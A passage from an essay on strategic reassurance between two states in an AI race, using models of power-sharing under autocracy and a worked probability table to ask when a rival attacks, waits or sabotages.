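Uneven AI progress could weaken A's partners abroad, just as surveillance could weaken the ruler's colleagues at home. Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that institutions for sharing power in a dictatorship work only if the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. By analogy, a treaty court or joint commission would do little to restrain A once B could no longer hurt it. A's ruler could make his promises more believable by giving his colleagues more power to remove him, but that would work against his reason for joining the pact, which was to make himself safer.

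AI that entrenched A's ruler would make it easier to predict who will govern A. If his yearly risk of losing office fell from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance of a new ruler within ten years would fall from 65 to 10 per cent. If half of all possible successors were aggressive, the chance that an aggressive one would replace him in that time would fall from 33 to 5 per cent, well below the 20 per cent at which B attacks.

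His own aims might still change. If they had a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance of this happening within ten years would be about 26 per cent, even if he was certain to remain in office. No colleague could then stop him. His entrenchment would therefore reassure B only if B trusted him not to change as his power grew.

### Does uncertainty make reassurance easier?

Patell and Guest conclude that A can hardly reassure B if B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They consider such certainty unrealistic. B may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it to destroy B's regime. A would then only have to reduce B's fear enough that war was not worthwhile. B might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case A's promise would not have to last forever.

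The table shows whether this conclusion holds in the earlier example, where B loses 100 if A succeeds, 20 if B attacks, and 2 if B tries a small act of sabotage with an even chance of working. The combined danger is the product of B's three estimates.

| B's situation | Advantage possible | A will get it | A would use it | Combined danger | If B can only attack or wait | If B can also sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
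| Certain of A's power | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | Attacks | Attacks |
| Doubtful about everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Waits | Sabotages |
| Worried | 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% | Attacks | Sabotages |
| Worried, then reassured about A's aims | 70% | 70% | 40% | 20% | Waits | Sabotages |
| Reassured about A's aims, but alarmed about its progress | 70% | 90% | 60% | 38% | Attacks | Attacks |

Patell and Guest are right about war. Though worried, B does not attack once its estimate of the chance that A is hostile falls from 70 to 40 per cent. If B were certain of A's power, that estimate would have to fall to 20 per cent.

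Preventing sabotage is much harder, because B resorts to it whenever the combined danger is above 4 per cent. Even the doubtful B in the table would leave A's projects alone only if it put the chance of hostility at 16 per cent or less. A promise that prevents a war might therefore still fail to preserve the pact.

The last row shows how a promise can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are close. A leading ruler who suddenly offers to put his chips in escrow may convince B that a breakthrough is expected. He would do better to offer the same terms early, as a routine part of the pact, when B has less reason to treat them as evidence about his AI.
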